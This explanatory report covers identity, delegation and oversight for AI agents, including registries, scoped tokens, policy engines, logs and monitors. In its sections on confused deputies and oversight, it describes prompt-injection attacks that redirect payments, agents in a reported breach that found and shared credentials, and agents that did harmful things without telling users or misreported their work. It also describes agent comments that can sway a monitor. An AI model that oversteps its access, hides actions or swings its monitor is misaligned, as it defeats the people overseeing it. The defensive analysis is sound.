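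The firm first registers the supply agent with a third-party registry, which ties the agent to the firm as its principal. The agent then receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pseudonymous" means the identifier does not reveal the firm's name. "Pairwise" means each relationship has its own identifier, so the paper supplier and the coffee supplier see different ones and cannot match them.

The firm also files an agent profile with the registry. The profile's contents can vary by industry, but Hadfield and colleagues think some fields should be standard.

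| Field | What it contains | Possible entry for the supply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bill of materials | The models the agent uses, the evaluations they have been through, and who provides the agent | The product's name, its underlying model and its test results |
| Principal | The legal person for whom the agent ultimately acts | The firm |
| Authorisation | What the agent may do, and who gave permission | Purchases up to £1,000, approved by the office manager |
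| Additional fields | Whatever the setting requires, such as the agent's general aim | Renewing office supply contracts |

Each counterparty decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or, if the agent permits it, ask the registry for particular fields. Someone selling a £5 stapler might check nothing, while a bank might want the authorisation and the principal's name before it moves a large sum.

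A neutral third party can hold the most sensitive information, including the link between the identifier and the firm, in what Hadfield and colleagues call a data escrow. The third party would release some or all of it only through due process of law after the agent had caused harm.

The design is a proposal with no trial results. Hadfield and colleagues say it needs no new legislation or government body and could begin with companies adopting existing and proposed standards. That makes it easier to start, but nobody would be required to join.

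### One purchase and one dispute

Suppose the supply agent is checking whether the firm is overpaying for toner. A data company sells a database of office-supply prices for £900, and its licence forbids buyers to republish it.

The agent first asks for a free sample, and the company checks nothing. When the agent tries to buy the full database, the company asks for the agent's identifier and sends two queries to the registry. The registry confirms that the identifier belongs to a registered agent and that the agent may make purchases up to £1,000. The company sells the agent the database without learning the firm's name, and keeps the identifier, the registry's answers and the order.

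This privacy is fragile. If the firm pays with a card in its own name, the company learns the firm's identity, and a supplier would also learn it if it had to deliver forty boxes of paper. Pseudonyms therefore give more protection while an agent is comparing prices than after it has bought something.

A month later, the company finds its database on a public website. A marker hidden in the file shows that it is the copy sold to the supply agent. The company has an identifier but doesn't know whom to sue, so it asks a court for the name behind the identifier. The judge agrees that the company has a plausible case of harm, and the escrow holder releases the firm's name.

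The firm replies that it never told the agent to publish anything. The records can show that the firm's registered agent bought the database within its spending limit, but not how the file reached the website or whether the firm must pay. Still, without the registry, the company could not have asked the firm for an explanation.

Court proceedings could easily cost more than the £900 database. A cheaper procedure would help people with small claims, but it would also make it easier to uncover someone's identity on a pretext. Hadfield and colleagues do not say how difficult it should be to obtain someone's identity, and Chan and colleagues list as an open question who may request identity information and under what conditions.

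### Copies, sub-agents and stolen IDs

The data company's case is fairly easy because one agent kept one identity throughout. If the firm runs forty copies of the supply agent under one identifier, it has the same problem it had with the shared password. Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of copies could also present one credential to inflate the count in a vote or a reputation system.

Each copy of an agent therefore needs its own credential. Large computer systems already give ordinary programs their own credentials. In SPIFFE, software on each machine checks a running program's properties before giving it a short-lived certificate, so another program on the same machine can't get that certificate just by requesting it. The payments company Block uses SPIFFE and related standards in production. The certificate identifies the running program but doesn't show what the agent inside it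 will do next. Tying a credential to secure hardware makes copying harder, though Otsuka and colleagues say it does not prove that only one copy exists.

If the firm makes a modified copy, or fork, of the supply agent and gives it new tools for negotiating leases, the firm still answers for both, but the original's certificate may no longer be accurate for the copy. One proposal would build a digital fingerprint of the model and software version into the agent's identity, so that any change to either would invalidate that identity. This would detect a change of model, but perhaps not new instructions to the same model, and it would presumably require a new credential after every routine update.

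Merged agents are even harder to identify, because if two firms combine their agents, the result may have memories and permissions from both. Hadfield and colleagues say an ID system should track an agent's ancestry and authorisations over time, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. In their outline of the workshop design, they do not explain how a registry would do this.

Sub-agents also need traceable IDs. If the supply agent creates a sub-agent for each contract, each sub-agent's ID should lead back to the supply agent and then to the firm. Chan and colleagues note that this would help investigators when an agent splits a harmful task among several sub-agents. But Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove, after a task has been handed over three or four times, which person authorised which agent to take the final action. In the Gravitee survey, only 24.4%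 of organisations reported full visibility into how their agents communicated with one another.

Anyone with a suitable computer can also download an open model and run an agent at home, where no provider can insist on registration. Hadfield and colleagues also worry about agents with no human principal running on poorly monitored machines. A registry won't reveal these agents, but it can give counterparties a reason to refuse them. For example, a bank can decline to open an account for an unregistered agent. Such refusals don't stop an agent that breaks into a website through a security flaw, because it doesn't need to identify itself to get in.

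Thieves may steal the IDs of registered agents. Even without stealing an ID, they could use an activity log linked to it to learn which agents handle money and which websites those agents visit, and then plant a prompt injection on one of those sites. A hijacked agent is especially hard to detect because its credentials are still valid while it carries out someone else's instructions.

### Signed requests and separate channels

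Signatures offer some protection against the use of stolen tokens. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. An agent that signs its requests also holds a private key, a secret number that it never sends to anyone. It uses the key to sign each request, including the web address, the time and a number it will not use again. The supplier checks the signature with a matching public key. A thief who copies a token from a log cannot sign a new request, and the supplier can reject a repeat of an old one.

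Otsuka and colleagues describe two ways to sign requests with a private key, DPoP and WIMSE proof tokens. The signature can travel with a request through several intermediaries, whereas an encrypted connection identifies only the machines at either end. A signature shows that the sender controls a key, but someone still has to link that key to a firm. Signing also offers no protection if a thief takes the private key.

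A website could instead give agents their own software interface, or even their own block of IP addresses, while people continued to use the ordinary site. Chan and colleagues call this an agent channel. The site could require IDs in the agent channel without asking human visitors for them. If malicious text began spreading from agent to agent, the site could close that channel and keep serving people. An interface designed for agents would also have fewer places to hide a prompt injection than a page full of text and images.

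Agents have to be willing to use a site's agent channel. Chan and colleagues suggest making it faster and simpler than the human site and allowing more requests through it. They warned in 2025 that this might be urgent, since agents then struggled with websites designed for people and would have less reason to switch once they had learned to use those sites. A site could also treat visitors who click faster than a person can as agents. This would miss slow agents, and some of the traffic would come from programs that agents had written rather than from the agents themselves.

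### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 after a dispute over whether an agent has to identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser and refusing to identify it as an AI agent. Amazon says outside agents must identify themselves and have its consent, while Perplexity says an agent inherits the permissions of the user it works for.

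In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Her order would have barred Comet from password-protected parts of the site, but stays during the appeal prevented it from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

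The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order on 4 August. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions about where to go next, but the user's own browser contacts Amazon. For the purposes of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, the judges treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

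The ruling did not give agents a general right to shop without identifying themselves. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court as limiting its holding to "access" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and leaving other claims open. Retailers can still try to enforce their terms of service, as Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) points out. A court might also rule differently on an agent that runs on a company's servers and contacts the shop directly.

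Amazon again asked the appeals court to block Perplexity and lost on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). It then filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 1 December, a federal judge in California removed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The courts have not yet decided whether Comet must identify itself.

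On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin reports that Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials, though Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse, so a site may not always need an agent's cooperation to detect it.

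Amazon and Perplexity both have commercial reasons for their positions. Amazon objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shop, while Perplexity says Amazon dislikes agents because they don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. An agent that identifies itself is easier to turn away, so developers will be reluctant to adopt IDs if shops use them mainly to exclude competitors. An ID system therefore probably needs rules for the sites that read IDs as well as the agents that carry them.

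### Anonymity, friction and worthless certificates

Some people have good reasons not to be traceable. Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. They also accept that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. A worker who asks an agent to send a journalist evidence of fraud, for example, should not have to rely on a registry to keep her name secret.

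Pseudonyms hide that name from the journalist and other counterparties, but the registry may still see who checks the agent's identifier and when. Otsuka and colleagues find a similar weakness in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a credential is valid without revealing its contents. The times and places of the checks can still reveal what an organisation's agents are doing. Investigators need to connect such events after an accident, but privacy depends on keeping them unlinked, and Otsuka and colleagues know of no framework that achieves both. The best available compromise is Hadfield and colleagues' recommendation to ask for identity only when an action could do serious damage, just as people already show identification to open a bank account but not to buy a newspaper with cash.

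The same restraint would limit the burden on people who never use agents. If a website demands an ID from every agent, it has to work out which visitors are agents, and some people will have to prove they are human. Tests that ask visitors to pick out traffic lights are unreliable, and an agent with no ID would benefit from passing as a person. A separate channel that agents use by choice would avoid some of this burden.

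Strict requirements can also backfire. Large companies can pay staff to manage credentials, while hobbyists and small organisations often can't. A system that rejects every agent without approved credentials would then favour wealthy operators over trustworthy ones. Otsuka and colleagues expect that some employees whose useful agents are blocked will move them to channels the company does not monitor.

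Certificates may also be worthless. For example, TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, sold a seal to websites whose privacy policies it claimed to have verified, but it often made no such checks, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites.

The likely explanation is adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, so a dubious shop has more reason to apply. If the certifier doesn't check carefully, the dubious shop can get the seal as easily as an honest one. Agent certificates could attract dubious operators in the same way, particularly if certifiers earn their fees from the operators they approve.

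Edelman's finding concerns one weak scheme for websites, so it does not show that all certification fails. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising the certifiers and making them disclose their methods. Claims about future behaviour would need the most scrutiny. A supplier can confirm a spending limit by telephoning the firm, but it has no comparable way to find out whether the agent will resist the next prompt injection.

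## Granting and limiting an agent's authority

An agent ID shows which agent is acting and who answers for it, but a travel company or a bank also needs to know what the agent may do. SpruceID (2026), a digital-identity company, recommends keeping an agent's identity separate from its permissions. The identity is long-lived and belongs to the organisation that owns the agent, while the permissions last for one task or session. The organisation can then change the agent's permissions every hour without giving it a new identity.

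Suppose the office manager has to visit a printer manufacturer in Vienna. On Monday she asks an agent to book the trip and authorises it to spend up to €800 until Friday. The agent creates a sub-agent to book the hotel and gives it €300 of the budget. While comparing hotels on Wednesday, the sub-agent opens a web page that contains an instruction to pay a €250 deposit into a stranger's bank account. Whether the firm loses the money depends on how much authority the sub-agent has and who checks the payment.

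### Passwords, keys and tokens

The easiest way to give the agent authority is to give it the manager's password for the firm's travel account. The agent could then do anything she can do there, including cancelling a colleague's flight, and could keep doing so after Friday until she changed the password. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said in August 2026 that people commonly share both personal and work credentials with agents. Its post, *Back to the Future*, describes this as one of several old security mistakes that companies are repeating in their hurry to use agents.

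Giving an agent a long-lived API key avoids sharing the manager's password, but the key usually gives broad access to a service and works for anyone who has it. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs, where an agent or a thief may find them.

A short-lived token can grant much narrower authority. For the trip, it could name the manager, the agent, the kind of booking allowed, the spending limit and its expiry time. A thief who found the token in a log after it expired could not use it.

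### Delegating to one agent

OAuth lets the manager delegate limited access without sharing her password. An authorisation server, which the firm might run itself, issues the tokens.

1. The agent asks the server for permission to book one trip to Vienna for up to €800 until Friday.
2. The server sends the manager to its own login page, so the agent never sees her password. The page shows what the agent is asking for.
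3. She approves, and the agent receives a single-use code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for a token. The server signs the token, so the travel company can detect any later change to it.
5. The agent sends the token with each booking request. The travel company checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the booking falls within the permission.

Each token may last only a few minutes. The server stores the manager's approval and issues new tokens until Friday, so she doesn't have to approve the trip again every time one expires.

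Ordinary OAuth permissions are too coarse for this example because they are usually fixed labels, such as "make bookings", that cannot specify a destination or a price. NIST points to a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions.

Even a detailed token can't enforce a total spending limit by itself. If the travel company only compares each booking with the €800 limit, it will accept a €500 flight in the morning and another in the afternoon, so someone has to keep a running total. If the agent books with several companies, they all need to check the same total, or the payment provider has to keep it for them.

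### Passing authority to a sub-agent

The trip agent should request a narrower token for the hotel sub-agent from the authorisation server, because a copy of the trip agent's own token would also let the sub-agent book flights and spend the whole budget.

| | Trip agent | Hotel sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for | The manager | The manager, through the trip agent |
| May do | Book one trip to Vienna | Book one hotel room in Vienna |
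| May spend | €800 in total | €300 of that €800 |
| Until | Friday | Friday at the latest |
| May delegate | Yes | No |

No agent in the chain can delegate more authority than it has. The trip agent cannot give the sub-agent a permission that the trip agent itself lacks, or let the sub-agent continue into the weekend. When the trip agent delegates €300 of its €800 budget, the server has to set that €300 aside, leaving €500 for the trip agent. If the server only checked that €300 is less than €800, the trip agent would keep its full budget and the two agents could spend €1,100 between them.

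Some tokens enforce part of this rule without a server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson et al., 2014) introduced one such design. The holder of a macaroon can add a restriction, such as "hotels only", before passing the token on. Each addition produces a new cryptographic signature from the old one, and the next holder can't reverse that step to remove the restriction. This keeps permissions from growing, but someone still has to track the spending.

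### Why longer chains remain unsolved

Suppose the sub-agent could also delegate, and handed the search to an agent at a hotel-comparison company, which then contacted the hotel's payment service. The service might receive a valid credential from the comparison company and a request for €400, but no record of the €300 limit. Permit.io, which sells authorisation software, describes this problem in *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*.

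Existing standards help only partly. OAuth's token-exchange standard, published in 2020, lets a token list the earlier agents in a chain. But services following the standard must base access decisions on the current agent and the token's main fields, treating the earlier agents as background information. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry a permission's context along the chain and help ensure that authority shrinks. WorkOS, another software vendor, says that NIST still treats longer chains as an open question, and warns companies that rely on them to "expect to pioneer".

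Even with a common format, the companies would have to agree on what a permission means, such as whether €300 includes the city's hotel tax. They would also need to trust one another's authorisation servers, and all of them would have to be told when a permission is cancelled.

The manager's intentions are even harder to pass on. She may have asked for somewhere quiet near the factory. The trip agent rephrases this for the sub-agent, which rephrases it again for the comparison company. Every token in the chain may be valid even if the final booking is nothing like what she wanted.

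### The confused deputy

The hostile web page can cause trouble even without a long chain, because the sub-agent has authority to spend the firm's money. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the underlying problem, using a case from a time-sharing company.

The company had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging information. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

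The compiler is the "confused deputy" because it held authority from both the company and the user and couldn't distinguish which it was using when it wrote to the file. Hardy's solution was to make users supply a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had no capability for the billing file, and so could not have passed one to the compiler.

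The hotel sub-agent is in a similar position, because it has access to the firm's money and whoever wrote the hostile page does not. A language model is also easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, which did not treat file names as instructions. Prompt injection works because the model receives both the trip agent's instructions and the web page as text.

Several reasonable checks would accept the €250 payment.

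| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the firm's server issue this token? | Accepts, because the token is genuine |
| Has the token expired? | Accepts, because it is still Wednesday |
| Is the amount within the limit? | Accepts, because €250 is less than €300 |
| Does the permission cover this kind of action? | Refuses if the sub-agent may only book hotels; accepts if it may make payments in general |
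| Is the payee an approved hotel? | Refuses, because the account belongs to a stranger |
| May the sub-agent connect to this payment site? | Refuses if the site is missing from a list of permitted addresses |

The spending limit is still useful because it caps the loss at €300, but the payee check addresses the attack most directly.

Suppose the fraudster lists a fake hotel on the travel company's site and persuades the sub-agent to book a room there for €250. Every check in the table would accept the booking. To catch it, the travel company would have to vet its hotels properly, or a person would have to notice something odd. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov, an identity-verification company, raised a related concern at an industry conference. It was worried about agents that can present a valid credential when nobody has verified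 the specific thing they intend to do.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The hotel sub-agent needs to read hotel listings and reserve a room, so it should not have access to the manager's e-mail or the firm's bank account. In a government example from FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a purchasing specialist may have access to several document stores, but an agent that summarises documents in one of them may only need to read a particular dataset.

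The principle is much older than AI agents, but it is harder to apply to them because nobody knows exactly what an agent will need. If the airline cancels the flight, the trip agent may have to book a train. A manager who tries to allow for every possibility will grant almost every permission. If she grants too little, the agent will keep asking for more, and she may start approving its requests without reading them.

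One compromise is to give the agent narrow access at first and add to it when the task changes. If a flight is cancelled, for example, the agent could request a token that lets it book one train journey and expires after the booking. This works best when a program can approve routine requests and a manager sees only the unusual ones.

Narrow tokens don't help much if an agent can find broader ones. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a security flaw or pick up abandoned credentials. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, lists credentials that outlast their agents among its main concerns. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the chair of Kantara's risk group cited the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information. A firm therefore has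 to remove old credentials as well as issue better ones.

### Taking the decision away from the model

The manager could instruct the agents to pay nobody except hotels. This might work most of the time, but the hostile page is designed to influence the same model that has to follow her instruction. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues that developers should put security controls outside the model's reasoning, in software that applies fixed rules. Such software checks the proposed payment against the firm's rules and does not take instructions from the web page, so it gives the same answer however persuasive the page is.

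Developers often write these rules into the agent's own program. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) consider this the weakest arrangement, because a fault in the program can disable both the agent and the check on it, and because the same team maintains both under the same deadlines. Oswal and Cadeddu propose a separate policy engine that decides whether an action may go ahead. They have a commercial interest in this proposal, since they work for Aurite AI, which is building such a product, but the engineering argument is sound.

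Oswal and Cadeddu follow one action, an e-mail to a counterparty, through their system. A payment by the hotel sub-agent would work in much the same way.

1. When the sub-agent starts, a small helper program beside it uses SPIFFE, the system for identifying running programs, to obtain a credential that expires within minutes.
2. The model decides to make a payment and fills in the payee and the amount.
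3. The sub-agent sends the proposed payment to the policy engine. The engine identifies the sub-agent from its secure connection, so a false name in the message makes no difference.
4. The engine checks whether anyone has switched the sub-agent off, then compares the payment and its details with the firm's rules.
5. It permits or refuses the payment and records the decision.

Permission to use a tool does little to limit what an agent can do with it. An ordinary network rule might let the sub-agent contact a payment service but could not distinguish paying a hotel bill from sending money to a stranger. Oswal and Cadeddu propose checking the action's parameters, such as the recipient of an e-mail, the amount of a payment or the type of record an agent wants to read. For the hotel, the rules could require an approved payee, the right dates and a price within the remaining budget.

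An engine that reads these details may also receive information it does not need. It needs the payee and the price, but probably not the manager's passport number. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that refusing unauthorised actions does not limit how much information an agent sends to the engine, so the firm needs a separate rule for that.

Their system refuses any type of action that nobody has defined. If the sub-agent tries to join a hotel loyalty scheme, the engine blocks and records the attempt, and the firm can later decide whether to allow such actions. The record has one entry for each type of action in an organisation, because a list of every attempt could grow without limit if an agent kept retrying a refused action. It includes parameter names but not their values, which might be confidential.

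The engine sends its decision to the agent, which then goes ahead or stops, so a hijacked agent might ignore a refusal. A firm could guard against this by having its payment service reject anything the engine has not approved. It could also keep the payment credentials in a separate service, so that the agent never holds them.

Oswal and Cadeddu report no measurements of how many attacks their system stops or how many tasks agents complete under it. The system runs in a few private pilots, and they say their paper is not an evaluation. They do describe a failure in which a program meant to verify records checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A firm that installs a policy engine should therefore send it a forbidden payment from time to time to confirm that the engine still blocks it.

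### Sandboxes and network limits

Permissions are less useful if an agent can reach the firm's files or money by another route. Many people run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, so the agents can open whatever those people can. NIST suggests running these agents in a sandbox instead.

A network allowlist adds another barrier by limiting the agent to listed addresses. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published practices for organisations that train and test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend strict allowlists, with traffic passing through a monitored gateway, and single-use infrastructure. They also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the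 set-up, which seems wise after the Hugging Face breach.

If a strict allowlist limits the hotel-search sub-agent to the travel company's site, the sub-agent will never see the hostile page, but it also won't see independent reviews or the hotels' own websites.

The firm could avoid this by using two sub-agents. The first could read the open web but would have no money and no access to private files. It would enter a hotel's listing number, dates and price in a form and pass that to the second, which could make a booking but would never open a web page. A hostile page might still lead the first sub-agent to choose a bad hotel, but it couldn't add a bank transfer, because the form has no field for one.

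### Payment mandates

A bank that receives a payment request usually can't see the permission behind it. A payment mandate is a digitally signed statement of what a person has authorised, and the seller and payment companies can check it themselves.

Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the manager signs a mandate for the purchase. If she is present when the agent is ready to buy, the mandate states the exact contents and price of the order. If she will be away, she signs a mandate in advance that sets the conditions within which the agent may buy. For the trip, those conditions could be the destination, the €800 limit and the Friday deadline. A further mandate shows the payment network that an agent took part.

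A mandate could stop the payment to the stranger if it restricted the type of seller and the payment company enforced the restriction. It would also give the firm, the hotel and the bank the same evidence if they later disagreed about what the manager had approved. But it offers no protection if the agent can pay another way, such as with a card saved in the manager's browser.

Firms can get some of the same protection from ordinary payment controls. A virtual card with a €300 limit that works only at hotels would also block the transfer. It wouldn't record what the manager wanted, but the firm could use it without waiting for sellers to adopt a new protocol.

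### NIST's ten tenets

NIST brought many of these ideas together in ten tenets, published on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). The tenets apply to businesses and consumers, and draw on more than 600 responses to an earlier concept paper. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes what they require together.

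| What the tenets require | What this means for the trip | How far current technology goes |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it | The hotel sub-agent has its own credential, which leads back to the trip agent and the manager | Works for simple delegation within a firm; long chains and consumer agents remain difficult |
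| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The sub-agent can book one hotel for up to €300 until Friday | Suitable tokens exist, but many systems still grant broad access |
| What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | A policy engine refuses the payment to the stranger | Available, though people still have to write good rules |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | The manager decides whether to exceed €800 | Easy to add, but too many requests lead people to approve without thinking |
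| Agents leave a tamper-evident record that they cannot alter | The sub-agent cannot delete its attempted payment | Oswal and Cadeddu have built one, though an operator with enough access could still rewrite it |

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The largest gap is probably tracing authority through several handovers. Consumer agents are another gap, because a shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. NIST says work on binding agents' credentials to their users is at an early stage.

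According to Biometric Update, a system needs all four tenets to prevent a confused deputy attack: delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. In the Vienna example, delegation establishes whose authority the sub-agent is using, and least privilege removes its ability to make general payments. Policy separation puts the access decision outside the model, and a deterministic rule produces the same result every time.

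### What strict limits cost

An agent that is allowed to do nothing is safe but useless, so a set of limits should also be judged by how many legitimate tasks it prevents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) tested CaMeL, a strict system that separates planning from reading.

In CaMeL, one model receives the user's request but no outside material, and writes a short program to carry it out. For the hotel, the program might search the listings, choose a room under €300 and book it. A second model reads the web pages and extracts the values the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before each action. The hostile page could supply a false price, but it couldn't add a new step to the program.

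AgentDojo tests agents on 97 tasks in settings such as e-mail, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of them with a provable security guarantee, while an agent without this defence completed 84%. This is a modest loss, about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent could do. The first version of the paper reported only 67% for CaMeL, so the loss depends partly on how well engineers build the system.

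The guarantee depends on security rules that someone has to write, and it doesn't cover everything a hostile page could do. For example, the page might cause the second model to return a misleading summary of a hotel, and the manager might believe it.

The loss of performance can be much greater when an agent has to react to what it sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar separation to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner had to write the whole plan, with branches for different situations, before the agent saw the screen. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the protected system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also change what appeared on the screen to steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, so the system needed further defences.

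These results suggest that strict separation suits routine purchases better than open-ended work. Booking a hotel follows a fairly predictable sequence, while resolving a dispute with the hotel may depend on the hotel's next e-mail. A firm could reserve the strictest controls for payments and let the agent work more freely when it is only reading or drafting.

A separate policy engine also has practical drawbacks. Oswal and Cadeddu report that each check adds a delay before the agent can act. Every agent also needs a helper program to manage its credentials, which in their experience has been the biggest obstacle to adoption. The controlled version of an agent takes several times as much code as the uncontrolled one, though the firm can reuse most of it for later agents.

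If the engine fails, it can also stop every agent that depends on it, because the system may refuse all actions until the engine recovers. The manager might miss a cheap fare while she waits. Oswal and Cadeddu think refusing all actions is the right choice for a security control, since one that allows every action during a fault offers no protection when it may be needed most. They accept that checks inside the agent's own program are enough when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with nobody outside the firm, and never has to prove to an outsider what it did.

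## Recording, monitoring and human approval

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do harm. Suppose the supply agent is allowed to edit supplier records in the firm's purchasing system. It reads an e-mail, apparently from the cleaning company, that asks customers to pay into a new bank account, and it prepares to update the company's record. A policy engine with simple rules would allow the update, because the agent has permission to edit records and the cleaning company is an approved supplier. But if the e-mail is a forgery, the firm's next payment for cleaning will go to a fraudster.

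To prevent this, a person or a program has to examine the change before it takes effect. Chan and colleagues call a system that does this an oversight layer. It has a monitor, which detects when an agent's action needs outside intervention, and an interface for intervening.

### One action, step by step

1. The agent submits the new bank details. The purchasing system holds the change and writes an entry in a log.
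2. An automated monitor scores the change for risk. Fraudsters often send false bank details by e-mail, so the score is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The firm has set a threshold of 0.5. A change with a lower score would go ahead, but this one goes to the office manager.
4. She sees the e-mail and both account numbers. She telephones the cleaning company on a number she already has, learns that it has not changed banks, and refuses the change.
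5. The system logs her decision, keeps the old account number and informs the agent.

Instead of refusing an action, the person who intervenes could give the agent information it lacks, or help it out of a loop without restarting the whole task. If there are too many alerts for people to handle, a trusted program could make some of the decisions.

The layer also produces evidence. If the manager had approved the change, the log would show it, which would matter in a dispute over the lost money. Chan and colleagues add that a history of refusals would show which agents need the most correction, and insurers could use it to set premiums.

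The market may not provide enough of these controls, because a company that earns money when its agents buy things or view advertisements may hesitate to let users restrict those activities.

### What a useful record contains

The purchasing system should write the log so that the agent cannot edit it. A useful entry for the bank details would look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent instance | Supply agent, copy 14, with its model and software version |
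| Principal | The firm; the office manager set the task |
| Authority used | Permission to edit supplier records, issued on Monday and valid until Friday |
| Inputs | E-mail received at 9.12, with its sender and full text |
| Action | Replace the cleaning company's account number with a new one |
| Review | Monitor's score 0.8; the manager refused at 9.31 |
| Result | Account number unchanged |

The authority field lets the firm work out whether an agent exceeded its permissions or the permissions were too broad. The inputs let the firm trace a bad change to the forged e-mail and find other copies of the agent that read the same message. Inputs are the most sensitive part of the record, so the firm could keep their full text in a separate store that only investigators can open.

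Chained hashes make it possible to detect later changes to the log. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different string. In a chained log, the system calculates each entry's hash from that entry together with the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

If someone alters entry 2 to hide a bad payment, an auditor who recalculates h₂ will get a different string from the one in the log. The forger could also replace h₂, but then h₃ would no longer match, and so on to the end of the log.

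Someone who controls the entire log can still alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. The firm can guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, since the forger would then have to change the auditor's copy too. But a hash chain can't reveal an action that was never logged, or an entry that was false when it was written.

### Why an agent's explanation is weaker evidence

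An agent can write a plausible explanation for almost anything it does, but it may leave out the part that matters. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where a fact on one page made an action on another page harmful. In three sets of results, agents carried out the harmful action without telling the user in 76.7%, 50.3% and 14.5% of runs. They carried it out and told the user in at most 1.6% of runs.

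The researchers used the server's log to find out what the agents had seen. Agents usually reached the page with the decisive fact and went ahead anyway. When the fact was in an e-mail that the task didn't require them to open, most agents didn't open it, but eight of the nine runs that did stopped before doing harm. An investigator would want to distinguish these cases, because an agent that ignores a warning needs a different remedy from one that never saw it.

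Even an honest summary may be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was ordering food through an agent. The agent reported adding three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. A record from the restaurant's website would have shown the error.

An agent's explanation can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's comments or the material the agent has read. Anthropic removed the comments so that the agent could not talk the monitor into a bad decision. When Anthropic restored both the comments and the material, the monitor did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

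The agent's reasoning is still worth recording because it may reveal a harmful plan even when each separate action looks innocent. Anthropic treats monitoring of reasoning as a complement to monitoring of actions. However, investigators shouldn't rely on the recorded reasoning to establish what happened.

### Automated monitors

A monitor can be a fixed rule, such as one that flags every change of bank details, or a statistical model like those banks use to detect card fraud. It can also be another language model. In auto mode, Claude Code uses a language model to decide whether to allow actions that it would otherwise ask the user to approve.

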